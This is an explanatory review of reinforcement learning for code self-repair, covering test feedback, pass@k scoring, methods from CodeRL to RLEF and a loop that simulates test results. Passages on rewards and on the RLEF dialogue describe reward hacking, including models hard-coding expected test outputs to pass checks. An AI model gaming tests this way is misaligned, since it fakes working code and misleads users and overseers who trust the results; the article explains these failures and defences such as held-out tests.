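# Self-repair of generated code with simulated test results: multi-turn reinforcement learning and the evidence for it

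## Background: tests, feedback and reinforcement learning for code

In self-repair, a language model revises a program it wrote after receiving feedback on whether the program works. Usually this is real feedback, which comes from running the program on a few test cases and showing the model the results. Newer work uses simulated feedback, in which a language model reads the program and an input and predicts what the program would print, and the repair loop treats that prediction as a test result. Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, trained models to make such predictions about their own programs. It is still an open question how far predicted results can replace real ones.

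### How a program is set and judged

The model receives a problem statement in ordinary language and answers with a program. Take an invented problem: read a line of whole numbers and print the largest. The statement comes with two example tests. For the input `3 7 2` the right output is `7`, and for `-4 -1` it is `-1`. A first attempt might look like this:

```
best = 0
for x in map(int, input().split()):
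    if x > best:
        best = x
print(best)
```

The program keeps the largest number seen so far, starting from 0. It passes the first test but fails the second, where it prints 0, because no negative number is greater than 0. A careless repair starts `best` at -1000. That version passes both tests but is still wrong, because it prints -1000 whenever every number in the line is below -1000. A correct version starts from the first number in the line.

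The two example tests are public, which means the model may see them while it works. Only a further test, such as `-5000 -2000`, separates the careless repair from the correct program. Such tests make up the private set, which the model never sees and which determines whether the program counts as correct. Contest problems usually come with one to four public tests, according to Maimon and colleagues, and a larger private set that also covers edge cases and running time. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for keeping the sets apart. Held-out tests catch a model that could copy expected outputs it has seen into its next program, and a small public set makes each round of feedback faster.

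In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) released CodeContests, one of two datasets that recur in this work. It has 13,328 training problems, 117 validation problems and 165 test problems, split by date so that every test problem is newer than the training data. Test problems have on average 1.7 example tests, 9.4 hidden tests from the contest site and 192.7 generated tests. Li and colleagues generated tests by making small random changes to existing inputs, and kept a new input only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output on it.

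They checked accepted programs by hand, one for each of 50 problems, and found that 62% of those that passed the original tests were wrong. After they added generated tests and removed problems with too few tests, 4% were wrong, though 46% were either wrong or too slow. Feedback from running real tests can therefore be mistaken, and "correct" in these studies means that a program passed the available tests.

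A model may have seen a benchmark's test problems during training. To address this, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) built *LiveCodeBench* from problems on three contest sites and recorded each problem's release date, so that evaluators can use only problems newer than a given model's training data. LiveCodeBench had 511 problems by May 2024, with about 17 tests each, and has grown since. Maimon and colleagues evaluate on both CodeContests and LiveCodeBench. Their "DMC" set combines the 282 validation and test problems of CodeContests, and their "LCB-IO" set contains the 287 problems from the sixth version of LiveCodeBench in which a program reads and prints text.

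### Counting successes

Models answer differently each time, so evaluators draw several programs per problem. Suppose a model writes five programs for the largest-number problem: two correct ones, one that starts from -1000 and two that start from 0. The standard score, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k sampled programs is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n programs, with n at least as large as k, counting the c correct ones, and computing

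$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

for each problem before averaging over problems. The fraction is the share of all possible k-program subsets that contain no correct program. Here n is 5, c is 2, and for k = 2 there are 3 all-wrong pairs among 10 possible pairs, so pass@2 is 0.7. A tempting shortcut takes the success rate of 2 in 5 and computes 1 − (1 − 0.4)², which gives 0.64. The shortcut is biased: it treats the draws as if the same wrong program could come up twice.

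Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k describes the best of k programs as picked by an oracle that already knows the test results. A user without the private tests cannot choose this way, so Li and colleagues use n@k, the share of problems solved when a system samples k programs but may submit only n of them for final judgement, choosing with public information alone. (This n counts submissions, unlike the n in the estimator.) When n equals k, the system can submit every program, so n@k equals pass@k.

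For 1@2 in the example, we draw two programs, run the public tests, and submit one that passes. In 9 of the 10 pairs, at least one program passes both public tests. Two of the three programs that pass them are correct, so 1@2 is 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, which is between pass@1 (0.4) and pass@2 (0.7).

Best@k is the accuracy of the single program that a stated rule selects from k samples. Maimon and colleagues select the program predicted to pass the most public tests and break ties at random. They estimate the score from 20 programs per problem. In the example, perfect predictions give a best@2 of 0.6, the same as real execution. If the model wrongly predicts that the programs starting from 0 print `-1` on the second public test, all five programs tie, the choice is random, and best@2 drops to 0.4. This loss of 0.2 is a simulation gap, the drop in score when simulated feedback replaces real feedback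 and all else stays the same.

A repair loop may write several programs in one attempt at a problem, so its score depends on whether each program is counted. Gehring and colleagues count every response, or turn, as a sample, so a single attempt with up to three programs is scored as 1@3. In *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?*, Zheng, Decugis and colleagues (2024) found that pass@10 for Llama 3.1 70B kept rising as they allowed more turns, but under a fixed budget of 100 programs and 10 submissions, the best allocation used at most three turns per attempt. Pass@k favors repair loops because it doesn't count the extra programs. This applies to the pass@k scores reported by Maimon and colleagues, whose loop may write up to ten programs per attempt.

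### From imitation to reward

Training for these tasks usually has two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model sees example prompts with good answers, and training adjusts its weights to make each token (a word or piece of a word) in those answers more probable. This teaches the model to imitate the answers, but doesn't take into account whether the programs it writes itself work.

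Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. The model is called the policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible next outputs given the exchange so far. In Gehring and colleagues' description of the repair loop, the first observation is the problem statement, an action is a complete response containing a program, and later observations add the test results. A rollout is one complete attempt, including all its turns, and it ends with a reward, a number that scores the result. Gehring and colleagues give a reward of 1 if the final program passes all public and private tests, and -1 if it fails any. A response without valid code receives a penalty of 0.2.

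A score of this kind does not require a human or trained judge. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which a checking function replaces the learned reward model. The objective is the checked reward minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the model that training began with. Limiting this drift is useful because, in the *Tulu 3* experiments on mathematics and instruction following, larger drift typically meant a lower average score across all benchmarks, even where the rewarded skill improved.

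A raw reward does not show whether an attempt was better than usual, so training algorithms use the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline. Gehring and colleagues train a second network to predict the expected reward and use its prediction as the baseline. *CWM* (2025), Meta's report on a 32-billion-parameter open model for code, instead draws eight rollouts for each problem and uses their average reward as the baseline. If two of the eight programs are correct, the rewards are two of +1 and six of -1, the average is -0.5, and the advantages are +1.5 for the correct programs and -0.5 for the others. (*CWM* weights the average by length, which makes no difference when all rollouts are equally long.) The update then raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in the rest. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the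 algorithm skips the problem.

The update leaves out tokens from the environment, such as test results, because the policy did not generate them. It also clips the effect of any single step on a token's probability, and the *CWM* team found the KL penalty unnecessary with this clipping. Maimon and colleagues reuse this algorithm, also with groups of eight. They reward the model on two tasks, solving contest problems and output prediction, which requires stating what a given program prints on a given input. A correct prediction earns +1 and a wrong one -1.

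### Three uses of a test result

A code-generation system can give a test result to the model to read, use it to choose among finished programs, or use it as the reward in reinforcement learning. The result can be real or simulated in each case, and the harm from a wrong result depends on how it is used.

When a test result is used as an observation, it is added to the prompt before the next revision. For the program that starts from 0, the prompt might include the input `-4 -1`, the expected output `-1` and the actual output `0`. Zheng, Decugis and colleagues tried several levels of detail, from a bare pass or fail to a debugger's record of intermediate values. RLEF (reinforcement learning from execution feedback), the method of Gehring and colleagues, uses real results as observations. Self-RLEF, the variant of Maimon and colleagues, uses the model's own predictions instead once training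 is over. A wrongly predicted failure can lead the model to break working code, and a missed failure can end the loop with a bug still in place, but either error affects only the problem being solved.

Tests can be used to select among generated programs without revising them. AlphaCode, by Li and colleagues, sampled a very large number of programs per problem and ran them on the example tests, which removed about 99% of them. The best@k rule of Maimon and colleagues selects programs using predicted outputs instead. Selection depends only on how the candidates rank, so a simulator's mistake doesn't affect the result if it is the same for every candidate.

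When the test result is used as the reward, it changes the model's weights, so an error in the result can affect the model's answers to every later problem. If the checker regularly passes a certain kind of wrong program, training makes that kind more common. This is one route to reward hacking, where a policy raises its measured reward by exploiting flaws in the measurement. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) studies a related case in which a judge's yes-or-no verdicts on a list of criteria replace unit tests. The reward is a weighted sum of those verdicts, so the judge's errors directly affect it.

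Maimon and colleagues simulate observations and selection but use real rewards. The feedback that the model reads during training is also real, so their method needs code execution for training but not for use. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) simulates observations, selection and rewards for whole software repositories. Its surrogate environment, a learned model that replaces the real machine, predicts the output of an agent's commands, the final test report and the pass-or-fail reward. It also uses the predicted verdicts to choose among candidate fixes.

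### Simulated execution and self-written tests

For the input `-4 -1`, a model can read the program that starts from 0 and predict its output, `0`, or it can read only the problem statement and predict the correct answer, `-1`. Jain and colleagues test these as separate tasks, "code execution" and "test output prediction". The first task is simulated execution, while the second amounts to writing a test and requires solving the problem for that input without looking at any program.

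A repair loop detects a bug when a program's output differs from the expected output, so it needs both. Public tests supply the expected output, which leaves the model to predict only the program's output. Where no public tests exist, the model must write its own, and a wrong expected output will make a correct program appear to fail even if the simulation is accurate. The two predictions can also bias each other. A model that sees the expected output while tracing its own program may predict that output even when the program would produce a different one. Maimon and colleagues guard against this by running each simulation in a fresh prompt that contains the program and the input but neither the expected output nor the reasoning behind the program.

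### Why avoid running the code?

An interpreter makes no prediction errors, so simulating a program makes sense only when there is a practical reason not to run it. Maimon and colleagues list several: setting up the environment, managing the other software a program needs, code that is unfinished or cannot run, and sandboxing, which means isolating untrusted programs from the rest of the machine. Sandboxing applies even to tiny programs. Chen and colleagues built a sandbox with its own firewall rules for 164 short Python exercises, because generated code is often wrong and may do harm when it runs.

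Whole repositories take much more work to set up. Each project needs its own libraries in the right versions, so researchers usually package them as a container image, a self-contained copy of everything the project needs to run. The *CWM* team built more than 35,000 such images. Sun and colleagues note that many projects cannot be built reliably, which keeps them out of the training data.

In *SWE-MiniSandbox*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the storage and time needed to run tasks in containers. The images for the roughly 2,400 tasks in the training set SWE-Gym take up about 6 terabytes, and those for the 500 tasks in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified take up 605 gigabytes. In their container-based training runs, a rollout lasted around six minutes, of which preparing the environment took about 90 seconds and computing the reward about 15 seconds. Without simulating anything, they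 used lighter isolation through the Linux kernel to reduce the benchmark's storage to 89 gigabytes and preparation to about 24 seconds, with similar scores after training. A good part of the storage and time therefore comes from how the environments are packaged, and better engineering is an alternative to simulation for reducing it.

This kind of engineering helps less when the program itself is slow. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose programs train machine-learning models, where a single run can take up to nine hours.

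Contest programs have almost none of these problems. Each is a single file that reads and prints text, and it needs little beyond a standard interpreter. Codeforces, a contest site, allows 2 seconds and 256 megabytes of memory for "Backspace", a problem that both Li and colleagues and Maimon and colleagues use as an illustration. To simulate a run of the same program, a large model has to write out a long chain of reasoning, so simulation seems to save little. But because running a contest program takes so little compute, every prediction can be checked against a real result. Maimon and colleagues acknowledge that their method is so far limited to single-file contest problems. The case for simulation is strongest for repositories and long training jobs, but repository outputs are also harder to predict, because a small edit can have effects far away in the code.

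## Training runs with real test results, from CodeRL to RLEF

The earliest of these training runs converted each program's test result into a number, which determined how much training raised or lowered the probability of that program. The model did not receive the result as input. RLEF later added the result to the prompt as text, so that a model could learn to repair its own programs by trial and error.

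### A grade and a critic

In *CodeRL* (2022), Le, Wang and colleagues trained CodeT5, a code model with 770 million parameters, on programming problems with unit tests. A program received a reward of +1 if it passed every test, -0.3 if it ran but failed a test, -0.6 if it crashed and -1 if it did not compile. The graded penalties give partial credit, since a program that runs is usually closer to a solution than one that does not compile.

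A single number for a whole program doesn't show which tokens were at fault. Le and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the critic, to predict from the problem and the program which of the four outcomes the tests would produce. It was right more than 75% of the time. Its scores at each token weighted the update, so some parts of a program counted more than others. The critic is an early learned substitute for execution, though a coarse one, because it predicted only the category of outcome and not the program's output. It learned from the outcomes of real test runs.

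The critic also helped at inference, in a procedure called critic sampling. The system ran a batch of programs on the example tests. The critic selected promising opening segments from the programs that passed, and the model wrote new endings for them. It also selected the best candidates from the programs that failed, and a separate repair model rewrote them. The repair model received the failed program and the type of error, but not the program's output.

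Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *RLTF*, reran the released CodeRL model on APPS, a benchmark of 10,000 problems, half of them for testing. They measured a pass@1 of 1.30%, lower than the original paper's figure and the same as they got from CodeT5 with supervised fine-tuning alone, so the reward added no visible improvement at pass@1 in this rerun. The score rose to 2.69% with their own reimplementation of critic sampling, which uses the tests and the critic at inference. Some of that gain must come from extra sampling, because the procedure generated five programs at each refinement or repair step.

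### Finer rewards

Two programs can fail for different reasons and still receive the same reward of -0.3. The next three methods were meant to get more information out of each run.

*Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shojaee, Jain and colleagues, 2023) added two scores for resemblance to a reference solution. Its method, PPOCoder, parses the generated program and the reference into syntax trees and computes the share of the reference's subtrees that also appear in the generated program. It does the same with data-flow graphs, which record where each variable gets its value. Training uses PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm with clipped updates, and a KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point.

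The clearest effect was on compilation. In one task the model had to complete the last 25 tokens of a Python function. No tests existed, so the reward combined resemblance with whether the code compiled. The share that compiled rose from 52.1% to 97.7%, while the share that exactly matched the original code stayed at 42.6%. On APPS, which has tests, PPOCoder's pass@1 was 1.74%, against 1.71% for CodeRL in the same comparison. Shojaee and colleagues report a larger lead on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, where PPOCoder's pass@80 was 68.2% and CodeRL's was 63%. However, Liu and colleagues list CodeRL at 68.1% on MBPP. Resemblance is also a doubtful proxy for correctness. A program that sorts the numbers and prints the last one solves the largest-number problem, but it shares few subtrees with a reference that uses a loop.

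RLTF, the method of Liu and colleagues, uses no reference solution in its reward. If a program crashes and the error message names a line, the penalty applies only to the tokens of that line. If a program runs but fails some tests, an additional reward depends on the share it passes:

$$R = -0.3 + 1.3 \cdot \frac{N_{\text{pass}}}{N_{\text{pass}} + N_{\text{fail}}}$$

The largest-number program that starts from 0 passes one of its two public tests, so it would earn 0.35 on those tests alone. Liu and colleagues also trained online, with the current version of the model generating new programs throughout training, whereas CodeRL had learned from a fixed collection.

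Their ablation shows that the finer rewards added little for a model this weak. Pass@1 on APPS was 1.30% with supervised training alone, 1.37% with the whole-program reward, 1.41% with line-level penalties as well, and 1.45% with all three. The total gain is seven or eight of the 5,000 test problems, smaller than the difference between two groups' measurements of CodeRL, 1.71% and 1.30%. When Liu and colleagues applied the method to a larger model, crashes became rarer but a larger share of programs ran and gave wrong answers, so many programs had apparently moved from one kind of failure to another.

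*StepCoder* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) kept the four-level reward but gave the model easier tasks first. A long program with many branches is hard to get right in one attempt, so a weak model almost never gets a positive reward. At first, StepCoder's prompt includes most of a correct solution, and the model only has to finish it. Once the model succeeds often enough, the prompt includes less of the solution, until the model writes the whole program from the problem statement.

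StepCoder also leaves unexecuted code out of the update. In the largest-number program that starts from 0, the line `best = x` never runs on the input `-4 -1`, so the result gives no direct evidence about that line.

Dou and colleagues compared these methods on one newer model, the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct, using a cleaned version of APPS. Pass@1 was 29.2% before training and 29.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Plain PPO with the four-level reward reached 31.7%, PPOCoder 32.1%, RLTF 32.7% and StepCoder 36.1%. StepCoder fell to 34.6% without its curriculum of changed practice tasks, and to 35.5% without the masking of unexecuted code. On a model that could already solve a fair number of problems, a simple reward from real tests gave a clear gain. The more elaborate rewards added at most one more point, while StepCoder's curriculum and masking together added 4.4.

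In all four methods the policy learns from a numeric reward. RLTF uses the error message to find the faulty line, but only to decide where to apply the penalty. CodeRL's repair model comes closest to taking feedback as input, but that feedback is a label for the type of error, and the repair model is trained separately from the policy.

### The dialogue in RLEF

Gehring and colleagues used a single model for writing and repairing code, and gave it the full test results. The model has up to three attempts at each problem. After each attempt, the system runs the program on the public tests. If any test fails, the next prompt lists each failed test with its input, the expected output and the actual output. It also includes the stack trace if the program crashed, or a note if execution took too long. The prompt keeps the problem statement and all earlier attempts. The dialogue ends when a program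 passes every public test or after the third attempt, and the reward then depends partly on the private tests.

One of their transcripts shows how the different kinds of feedback work. The problem gives a range of whole numbers and asks for the largest remainder from dividing one number in the range by another that is no larger than it. For the range 8 to 26 the answer is 12, but the trained 70-billion-parameter model's first program printed 13. The second program used a sound method, trying every divisor in the range, but it would have taken about two minutes on one of the test's inputs, so the feedback reported a timeout. The third program computed the best divisor directly and passed all tests.

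Since the feedback contains expected outputs, the model could learn to hard-code them. For example, after reading that `-4 -1` should give `-1`, it could add a line that prints `-1` whenever the input is `-4 -1`. If the reward depended only on the public tests, this program would earn +1, and training would make such lines more common. The reward also depends on the private tests, so the program earns -1 instead. Liu and colleagues mention that models sometimes hard-code answers in an if-expression on MBPP, where the prompt contains the tests that decide correctness.

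Hiding the private tests can also leave a wrong program undetected until the dialogue ends. In the validation and test sets of CodeContests, the median problem has only one public test, which a wrong program can easily pass. The careless repair that starts from -1000 would pass both public tests of the largest-number problem and end the dialogue, so the model would receive a reward of -1 without a chance to fix the program. When models were shown results from up to 20 tests per problem at inference, including private ones, the 70B model's validation score rose from 37.5% to 40.4%, but the 8B model's test score fell from 16.0% to 14.4%.

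#### Reward and credit

The reward at turn t combines the outcome with a KL penalty:

$$R_t = r_t - \beta \left[ \log \pi(a_t \mid c_t) - \log \rho(a_t \mid c_t) \right]$$

Here a_t is the model's response, c_t is everything in the dialogue before it, π is the policy being trained and ρ is the model before this training. The outcome term r_t is the +1 or -1 for the final program, or the -0.2 for a response without valid code. Gehring and colleagues added the -0.2 because in early experiments the model sometimes produced invalid code in responses before the last. They set β to 0.05.

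The probability of a response is normally the product of its token probabilities, so the difference of logarithms in the penalty is a sum over tokens and tends to grow with length. This can push a model toward short answers, particularly in the early turns. Gehring and colleagues instead used the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which turns the sum into an average.

Gehring and colleagues treat every token as an action of the policy, but the network that supplies the baseline, called the value network, makes only one prediction V per turn, just before the response begins. The advantage is then

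$$A_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} R_i - V(c_t)$$

where T is the last turn, and every token in the response gets the same advantage. Suppose the first program fails a public test and the second passes everything. Leaving out the KL penalty, the sum is +1 from either turn, because later rewards count in full. If the value network predicted -0.4 before the first response and 0.2 before the second, the advantages are 1.4 and 0.8. So training also reinforces the failed first program, because the dialogue ended well. When Gehring and colleagues trained the value network to make a prediction at every token instead, the 8B model's test score dropped from 16.0% to 13.7%.

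### What training on the dialogue added

Gehring and colleagues trained the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1, an open model family from Meta, on the CodeContests training problems. On the test set, RLEF raised the 70B model's 1@3 score from 27.5% to 40.1%, a gain of about 21 of the 165 problems. The 8B model went from 10.5% to 16.0%. The best earlier result in their comparison was 29%, from AlphaCodium, a hand-built pipeline of GPT-4 prompts, with up to 100 samples and five submissions. A 34B Code Llama model that another group had trained using PPO and a plain unit-test reward scored 22.4% with 1,000 samples and ten submissions.

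The gain is smaller when the model can generate more programs. With 100 programs and ten submissions, the 70B model improved from 50.3% to 54.5%, a gain of 4.2 points compared with 12.6 at three programs. Gehring and colleagues take this as a sign that reinforcement learning made the outputs less diverse. It also suggests that the original model could already solve many of the problems gained at three programs if given enough tries. The 12.6-point gain is still a large practical improvement for someone who can generate only three programs.

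They also trained the same models in other ways to find out where the gain came from. The table gives 1@3 scores on the test set, in percent. "Independent" means three separate attempts without feedback, and "dialogue" means up to three turns with real test results.

| Training | 8B, independent | 8B, dialogue | 70B, independent | 70B, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 | 10.5 | 25.9 | 27.5 |
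| Supervised fine-tuning on successful dialogues | – | 10.0 | – | 27.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, single turn | 9.9 | 10.9 | 27.3 | 32.9 |
| RLEF | 9.5 | 16.0 | 30.3 | 40.1 |

Before training, neither model benefited much from the test results. The 8B model did better with independent attempts than with feedback, and both models often responded to feedback by repeating the same program. After RLEF, the 8B model was worse at independent attempts than before, so its whole gain came from later turns. The 70B model improved in both settings, and part of its gain came from writing better contest programs. Single-turn training also improved the 70B model's multi-turn results, but only to 32.9%.

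It is more surprising that supervised fine-tuning failed. Gehring and colleagues collected 313,639 successful dialogues from the original 70B model and trained both models to imitate the final, correct responses, but neither model improved on the test set. The paper does not establish why. One plausible reason is that this fine-tuning trains a model only on what worked, while reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of bad repairs.

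The RLEF paper also tested CodeRL's use of separate models for writing and repairing programs, this time with a modern model. A separate 8B repair model was fine-tuned to turn failed programs into correct ones, using 1.48 million failures from the single-turn run. The single-turn model scored 10.9% alone and 12.6% with the repair model, while RLEF, which uses one model for both jobs, scored 16.0%.

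The skill carried over to easier exercises with differently worded feedback. The 70B model's multi-turn score rose from 75.0% to 80.4% on HumanEval+, an extended version of the 164 Python exercises of Chen and colleagues, and from 70.2% to 72.2% on MBPP+. When Gehring and colleagues replaced the feedback with results from an unrelated problem, successful repairs became much rarer, so the trained models do use the feedback.

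Although training allowed only three turns, the models benefited from more. Pass@1, which does not account for the extra programs generated, kept rising as the turn limit increased. For a fixed number of programs, a limit of five turns gave the best results after RLEF, and raising it to ten did not help. The original 8B model mostly did best when it used the whole budget for independent attempts. RLEF therefore made it worthwhile to use some of the budget for repair, at least on contest problems.

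### Successors that still run the code

RLEF requires a lot of compute. A training run took about 20 hours, using 288 H100 processors for the 8B model and 2,304 for the 70B model, and the value network is a full language model. Two later methods are meant to simplify the training, and two others have the model write the tests.

#### µCode and one-step recoverability

Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, argue that repair doesn't need the machinery of multi-turn reinforcement learning. In chess a bad move can ruin the rest of the game. In the repair dialogue, a bad program costs a turn, but the model can still write a correct program on the next one, whatever it wrote before. They call this property one-step recoverability and define it through the advantage of the best possible policy:

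$$A^*(s, a) = Q^*(s, a) - V^*(s)$$

V* is the expected reward when the policy acts optimally from state s, and Q* is the expected reward when it first takes action a and then acts optimally. The definition requires A* to be at most 1, but A* is never positive because no action can beat optimal play. The useful limit is that one mistake can lower the expected reward by at most 1. Imitation learning works well under this limit because, if a learner makes errors at rate ε over T turns, its total loss grows in proportion to Tε. In tasks without recovery, the loss can grow with T²ε. With three turns, ε is multiplied by 3 in the first case and by 9 in the second.

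µCode repeats four steps in training. The current model works through dialogues with real test results. A second model, the verifier, learns from these results to score a program given only the problem. For each problem, the verifier picks the highest-scoring program collected so far. The model then learns by ordinary fine-tuning to write that program at every turn of every dialogue about the problem. This replaces RLEF's reward over the whole dialogue with a target for each turn, so training doesn't have to assign credit across turns.

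The argument assumes that the best next program depends only on the problem statement, not on the history, which is true for an ideal programmer with a complete statement. Gehring and colleagues instead treated the task as partially observable, because the private tests may check behavior that the statement does not fully describe. A real model also makes mistakes that the feedback reveals, so the history is useful even when the statement is complete.

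In the experiments, the model wrote five candidates per turn, and the system chose among them using public tests, with the verifier breaking ties. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, µCode scored 50.7% on MBPP and 41.7% on HumanEval. The baseline, which fine-tunes on dialogues that ended in a correct program, scored 47.9% and 39.6% with the same kind of selection. At 8 billion parameters the lead disappeared, with µCode scoring 68.8% to the baseline's 68.6% on MBPP and 62.2% to its 63.2% on HumanEval. Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues trained on only 374 short problems and did not compare against RLEF, so it is unclear whether the simplification would work on contest problems.

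Their comparison of selection rules is more relevant to simulated feedback, since the verifier, like CodeRL's critic, judges a program without running it. With the 1B model on MBPP, picking a candidate at random gave 37.9%, using the verifier alone gave 45.1%, and using the public tests alone gave 49.8%. The verifier thus achieved about 60% of the public tests' gain over random choice, and about half of it on HumanEval. With the 8B model on HumanEval, the verifier alone gave 60.4%, slightly better than the 59.1% from the public tests alone. In all of these runs, the model still read real test results between turns.

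#### MURPHY and group baselines

*MURPHY* (Ekbote, Lingam and colleagues, 2025) keeps the multi-turn reward but drops the value network. It builds on GRPO (group relative policy optimization). Like *CWM*, GRPO uses the group's average reward as the baseline, but it also divides by the standard deviation. GRPO normally trains on single responses, whereas *MURPHY* turns the dialogue into a tree. The model writes eight programs, and for each one that fails a test, it reads the real feedback and writes eight repairs. Two turns can produce up to 8 + 64 = 72 programs.

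The reward is the share of tests a program passes, and it is passed back up the tree from repairs to the programs they fix. In the main version, a failed program receives the highest reward among its repairs if that is higher than its own. For example, if a first program passes half the tests and one of its eight repairs passes all of them, the first program's reward rises from 0.5 to 1. The model thus learns to prefer first attempts that are easy to fix. But taking the maximum ignores how often repair succeeds, so a program with one successful repair gets the same reward as a program with eight. Ekbote and colleagues also describe a version that adds a discounted average of the repairs' rewards.

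The MURPHY experiments used 1,000 training problems and allowed up to three rounds of feedback in testing. With Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, MURPHY reached a pass@1 of 62.0% on MBPP, compared with 57.2% for ordinary GRPO with the same 72 programs per problem. On HumanEval, MURPHY scored 86.6% and GRPO 82.1%. On BigCodeBench-Hard, which is more difficult, the two were about equal, at 20.3% and 20.5%. With a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, MURPHY led on the two easier benchmarks but did worse on BigCodeBench-Hard than GRPO with eight programs per problem. MURPHY makes RLEF's kind of training easier to set up, but the evidence comes from small models and mostly from short exercises.

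#### Tests that the model writes itself

RLEF needs public tests, which Gehring and colleagues name as a limitation because in ordinary programming nobody may have written any. In *ReVeal* (2025), one model alternates between writing a program and checking it with tests it writes itself. The system runs the tests, and the model uses the results to revise the program. Training rewards both the checking and the final program. At inference, the solutions kept improving for up to 19 turns. RLEF gained nothing from a limit of ten turns, but that comparison held the total number of programs fixed, so the two results don't conflict.

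A self-written test can be wrong, and a model that learns from wrong tests may get worse. CURE, the method in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), addresses this in how it rewards tests. For each problem, one model writes several programs and several tests, and the system runs every program on every test. Tests that come with the training data determine the programs' rewards and which programs count as correct. If all the correct programs pass a self-written test, the test gains a point for each wrong program that fails it. If any correct program fails the test, it loses a point for each wrong program that passes.

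Suppose five programs attempt the largest-number problem. Two are correct, one starts from -1000, and two start from 0. A test with the input `-5000 -2000` and the expected output `-2000` rejects all three wrong programs and earns 3. The test `-4 -1` with the output `-1` rejects only the two that start from 0 and earns 2. The test `3 7 2` with the output `7` is correct, but every program passes it, so it earns 0. A mistaken test that expects `0` for `-4 -1` rejects both correct programs, accepts the two that start from 0, and earns -2. The reward therefore favors correct tests that expose wrong programs. Training still relies on the supplied tests, but afterwards the model can write tests for problems that come with none.

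A related method, UTRL, trains two models against each other. One writes tests to expose bugs in the other's programs, and the other writes programs to pass those tests. According to *RM -RF* (2026), a small Qwen model trained this way wrote better tests than GPT-4.1. All three methods still run each program to get its output, which Self-RLEF simulates.

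## The self-simulating repair loop, step by step

Self-RLEF keeps the repair dialogue of Gehring and colleagues but replaces the interpreter's output with the model's own prediction. The model therefore has to trace a program correctly and use the reported outputs to decide whether the program needs fixing. Maimon and colleagues first teach tracing by fine-tuning the model on executions written out as prose, then use reinforcement learning to train output prediction and repair together. They start from the base versions of three models, Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters and CWM with 32 billion. Their repair-loop results come from CWM.

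### Executions written out as prose

An execution trace records each line that a program runs and the values of its variables at that point. For the faulty largest-number program, which starts from 0, the input `-4 -1` gives roughly this trace:

```
variables before the line     line
(none)                        best = 0
best = 0                      for x in ...
x = -4                        if x > best:
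(no change)                   for x in ...
x = -1                        if x > best:
(no change)                   for x in ...
(no change)                   print(best)
```

The *CWM* team traced more than 120 million Python functions in a structured format like this. Maimon and colleagues turn the traces into ordinary sentences instead. The trace above might become: "`best` starts at 0. Neither -4 nor -1 is greater than 0, so `best` never changes, and the program prints 0."

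Prose is closer than a structured trace to the reasoning that language models already produce. It can also explain the purpose of a step, or cover a long loop in one sentence where a structured trace would list every pass. *CWM* gives the same reasons for building a prose dataset alongside its structured one. *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning* (2025), which also has a model translate traces into prose, adds that fine-tuning directly on raw traces may make a model worse at other kinds of reasoning.

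The dataset combines about 30 million functions from public code repositories with 35,000 CodeContests solutions written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Maimon and colleagues generated inputs for the functions by prompting a model and by fuzzing, which means trying random variations. For the contest solutions, they used the tests that come with the problems. They ran every program on its inputs, recorded the traces, and dropped any trace with more than 10,000 events or more than 1 megabyte of data. When the *CWM* team applied these limits to 262,000 contest solutions, about 33,000 remained. The fine-tuning data therefore contains few runs with very long loops.

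A second model, Qwen3-32B, then rewrote each trace as prose. Maimon and colleagues prompted it to give the specific values of variables at each step and warned it that the code might not do what its names suggest. It had to follow the trace even where the program was wrong, without suggesting fixes or mentioning the trace. It also had to state the program's final output in a form that a script could check. Maimon and colleagues discarded every example in which the stated output differed from the real one. About 80 million explanations of functions and 115,000 of contest programs remained. There are more explanations than programs because many programs ran on several inputs.

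This filter checks only the final output, so an explanation with a faulty step can stay in the data if its final answer is correct. One published sample traces a function that finds the largest sum of neighboring numbers in the list `1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0`. The explanation implies that a running value grows by 1 at each step, although it stays at 1, but still gives the correct result.

In fine-tuning, the prompt contains the program and an input and asks for a step-by-step explanation of the run. The target answer is the prose version of the trace. The prompt doesn't include the trace, so the model has to learn to produce the steps from the program and input alone. Maimon and colleagues mixed this data with two public collections of worked reasoning about mathematics and code, and trained on about 65 billion tokens. For the 7B model, this took around 20 hours on 128 H100 processors.

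The earlier *NEXT* (Ni, Allamanis and colleagues, 2024) put the real trace of a faulty program into the prompt, as comments beside the code, and asked the model to explain the bug and fix it. Without training, PaLM 2-L, a Google model, explained the error correctly in only about 30% of the samples they examined, and it sometimes mentioned exceptions absent from the trace. Ni and colleagues then sampled many explanations with fixes, fine-tuned the model on those whose fix passed the unit tests, and repeated the process. This raised the share of bugs the model fixed by 26.1 percentage points on a set of short, faulty Python programs. Ni and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it leads to a working fix, and Maimon and colleagues judge it by whether it ends in the right output, so neither method checks the steps in between.

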